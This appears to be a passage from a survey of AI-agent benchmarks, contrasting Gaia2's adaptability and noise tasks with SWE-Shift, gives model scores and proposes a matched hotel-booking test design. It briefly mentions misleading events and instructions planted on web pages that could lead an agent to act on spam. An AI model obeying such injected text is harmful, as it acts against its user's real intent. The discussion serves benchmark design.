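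### Adaptability and noise in Gaia2

Gaia2 separates two kinds of disturbance that SWE-Shift covers with one design. It has 1,120 tasks on a simulated phone with 12 apps, including email, chat, a calendar and a shop. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated world that keeps changing while the agent works, with a clock that runs while the model is thinking.

In the adaptability tasks, an event makes the agent's earlier work out of date. For example, a user is meeting a friend, Kaida, to view a property. Kaida replies after the agent has made the arrangements and reported to the user. If Kaida suggests another property or time, the agent should replace the listing and reschedule. The software also sends misleading events that resemble the relevant one.

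In the noise tasks, tools fail at random or change their format, and irrelevant messages such as spam arrive, but the right result stays the same. These tasks are copies of 160 tasks from a smaller version of the test, so the noise affects a mixture of tasks.

Kaida's reply resembles a user's message in that it reaches the agent as text mid-task, no tool reports an error, and it makes a correct calendar entry wrong. But the user foresaw the reply and said how to handle it, so the current intent does not change. The agent only has to notice that a condition has come true, as in DynaRev's conditional changes. The reply also comes from a friend, and the agent may act on it only because the user gave permission. When the hotel user asks for the airport instead, no earlier instruction prepares the agent for the change.

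Later work using the test doesn't always keep this distinction. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes adaptability as covering both user updates and events in the environment. But in Froger and colleagues' instructions to the task writers, adaptability events are always consequences of something the agent did earlier, such as a reply to its email.

The published comparison of the two splits covers models up to GPT-5, so it describes agents from 2025. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

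| Model | Adaptability | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 42.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 40.4 | 35.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 38.1 | 27.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | 24.0 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, with thinking | 16.2 | 6.9 |
| Grok-4 | 4.4 | 15.6 |

Eight of the 14 tested configurations scored lower on noise and six scored lower on adaptability, so neither kind of disturbance was consistently harder. Even a consistent gap would not have shown which kind is harder, because the two scores come from different tasks. A run also succeeds only if every stage does, so an agent that books the wrong property at the start fails the adaptability task however well it handles Kaida's reply. The test has no version of these tasks without the reply, so the score can't separate that error from a failure to adapt.

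The noise tasks do have such a control, and the result depends heavily on the amount of noise. Froger and colleagues ran Claude 4 Sonnet on the 160 tasks with different rates of tool errors and distracting events. It solved 31.2% without noise, 35.0% with a low level, 23.8% with the default level and 8.1% with a high level. These rates correspond to 50, 56, 38 and 13 successes, so the six-task gain at the low level is probably chance, but the fall from 50 to 13 at the high level is not. At the default level, Claude scored lower on noise than on adaptability, and Froger and colleagues could have widened or narrowed that gap by adjusting the error rate.

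Gaia2 is also hard to compare with tests of changing requests because its checker matches the agent's state-changing actions against an annotated list. An agent that puts an appointment in the wrong place and then corrects itself fails, even if the calendar is right at the end. τ-bench would accept the correction because it checks the final database.

### What a fair comparison would need

User changes and environment faults call for different responses. After a failed search, the best response is to keep pursuing the original request by other means. An agent that never gives up the original request could do very well in a test made only of such faults and then book the Alder for someone who now wants the airport. An agent that obeys any new text would pass a test made only of genuine user messages, but might then act on a spam email. Gaia2's misleading events and the instructions on web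 pages discussed earlier would expose that second agent, while InterruptBench would not.

A high score on environment faults is thus evidence that an agent notices errors, checks the current state and persists, but it doesn't measure whether the agent drops a superseded instruction. An agent that fails after a user's message may have understood the message but then damaged a collaborator's code or relied on an old test result, as Sol often did after other kinds of change.

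Neither test is careful enough to compare the sizes of the two effects. SWE-Shift comes closest, because each of the 12 programming tasks in its audit appears under two different changes. Fluentd's shutdown problem, for example, appears once with a replaced process and once with a reviewer's correction. Sol passed both Clean continuations and failed both Shifted ones, each time because its repair broke something it should have kept. But in three of the 12 tasks, one Clean continuation passed and the other failed, so the scenarios differ in more than the change. For example, Sol solved the DNS problem in gRPC, a networking library, in one Clean continuation and failed it in the other.

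Matching in the hotel search could begin from a saved state in which the agent has found the Alder and the Elm but booked nothing. The software could start four continuations from that state.

| Continuation | What happens | Steps left | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | Nothing | Sort, book | Alder |
| Undisturbed, repeated | Nothing | Sort, book | Alder |
| Fault | The session expires and the website loses both filters | Filter by location, filter by rating, sort, book | Alder |
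| User change | "I'd rather be near the airport" | Filter by location, filter by rating, sort, book | Cedar |

Repeating the undisturbed continuation measures how much results vary by chance. The fault and the user change leave the agent with the same number of steps, so extra work alone can't explain a difference between them. A separate run where the user asks for the airport from the beginning would show whether the Cedar is easier or harder to book than the Alder. IntentFlux controls for conversation length in a similar way, but its tasks contain no environment faults to compare with.

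The number of steps is only one measure of severity. The expired session produces an error, while the agent has to notice the airport message without one, and the test should measure this difference too. A builder could vary the signal by having the website lose the filters without an error, or by having the user say nothing until the agent proposes the Alder. Comparing all four versions would separate the effect of a missing signal from the effect of a new goal, which SWE-Shift and Gaia2 do not do.
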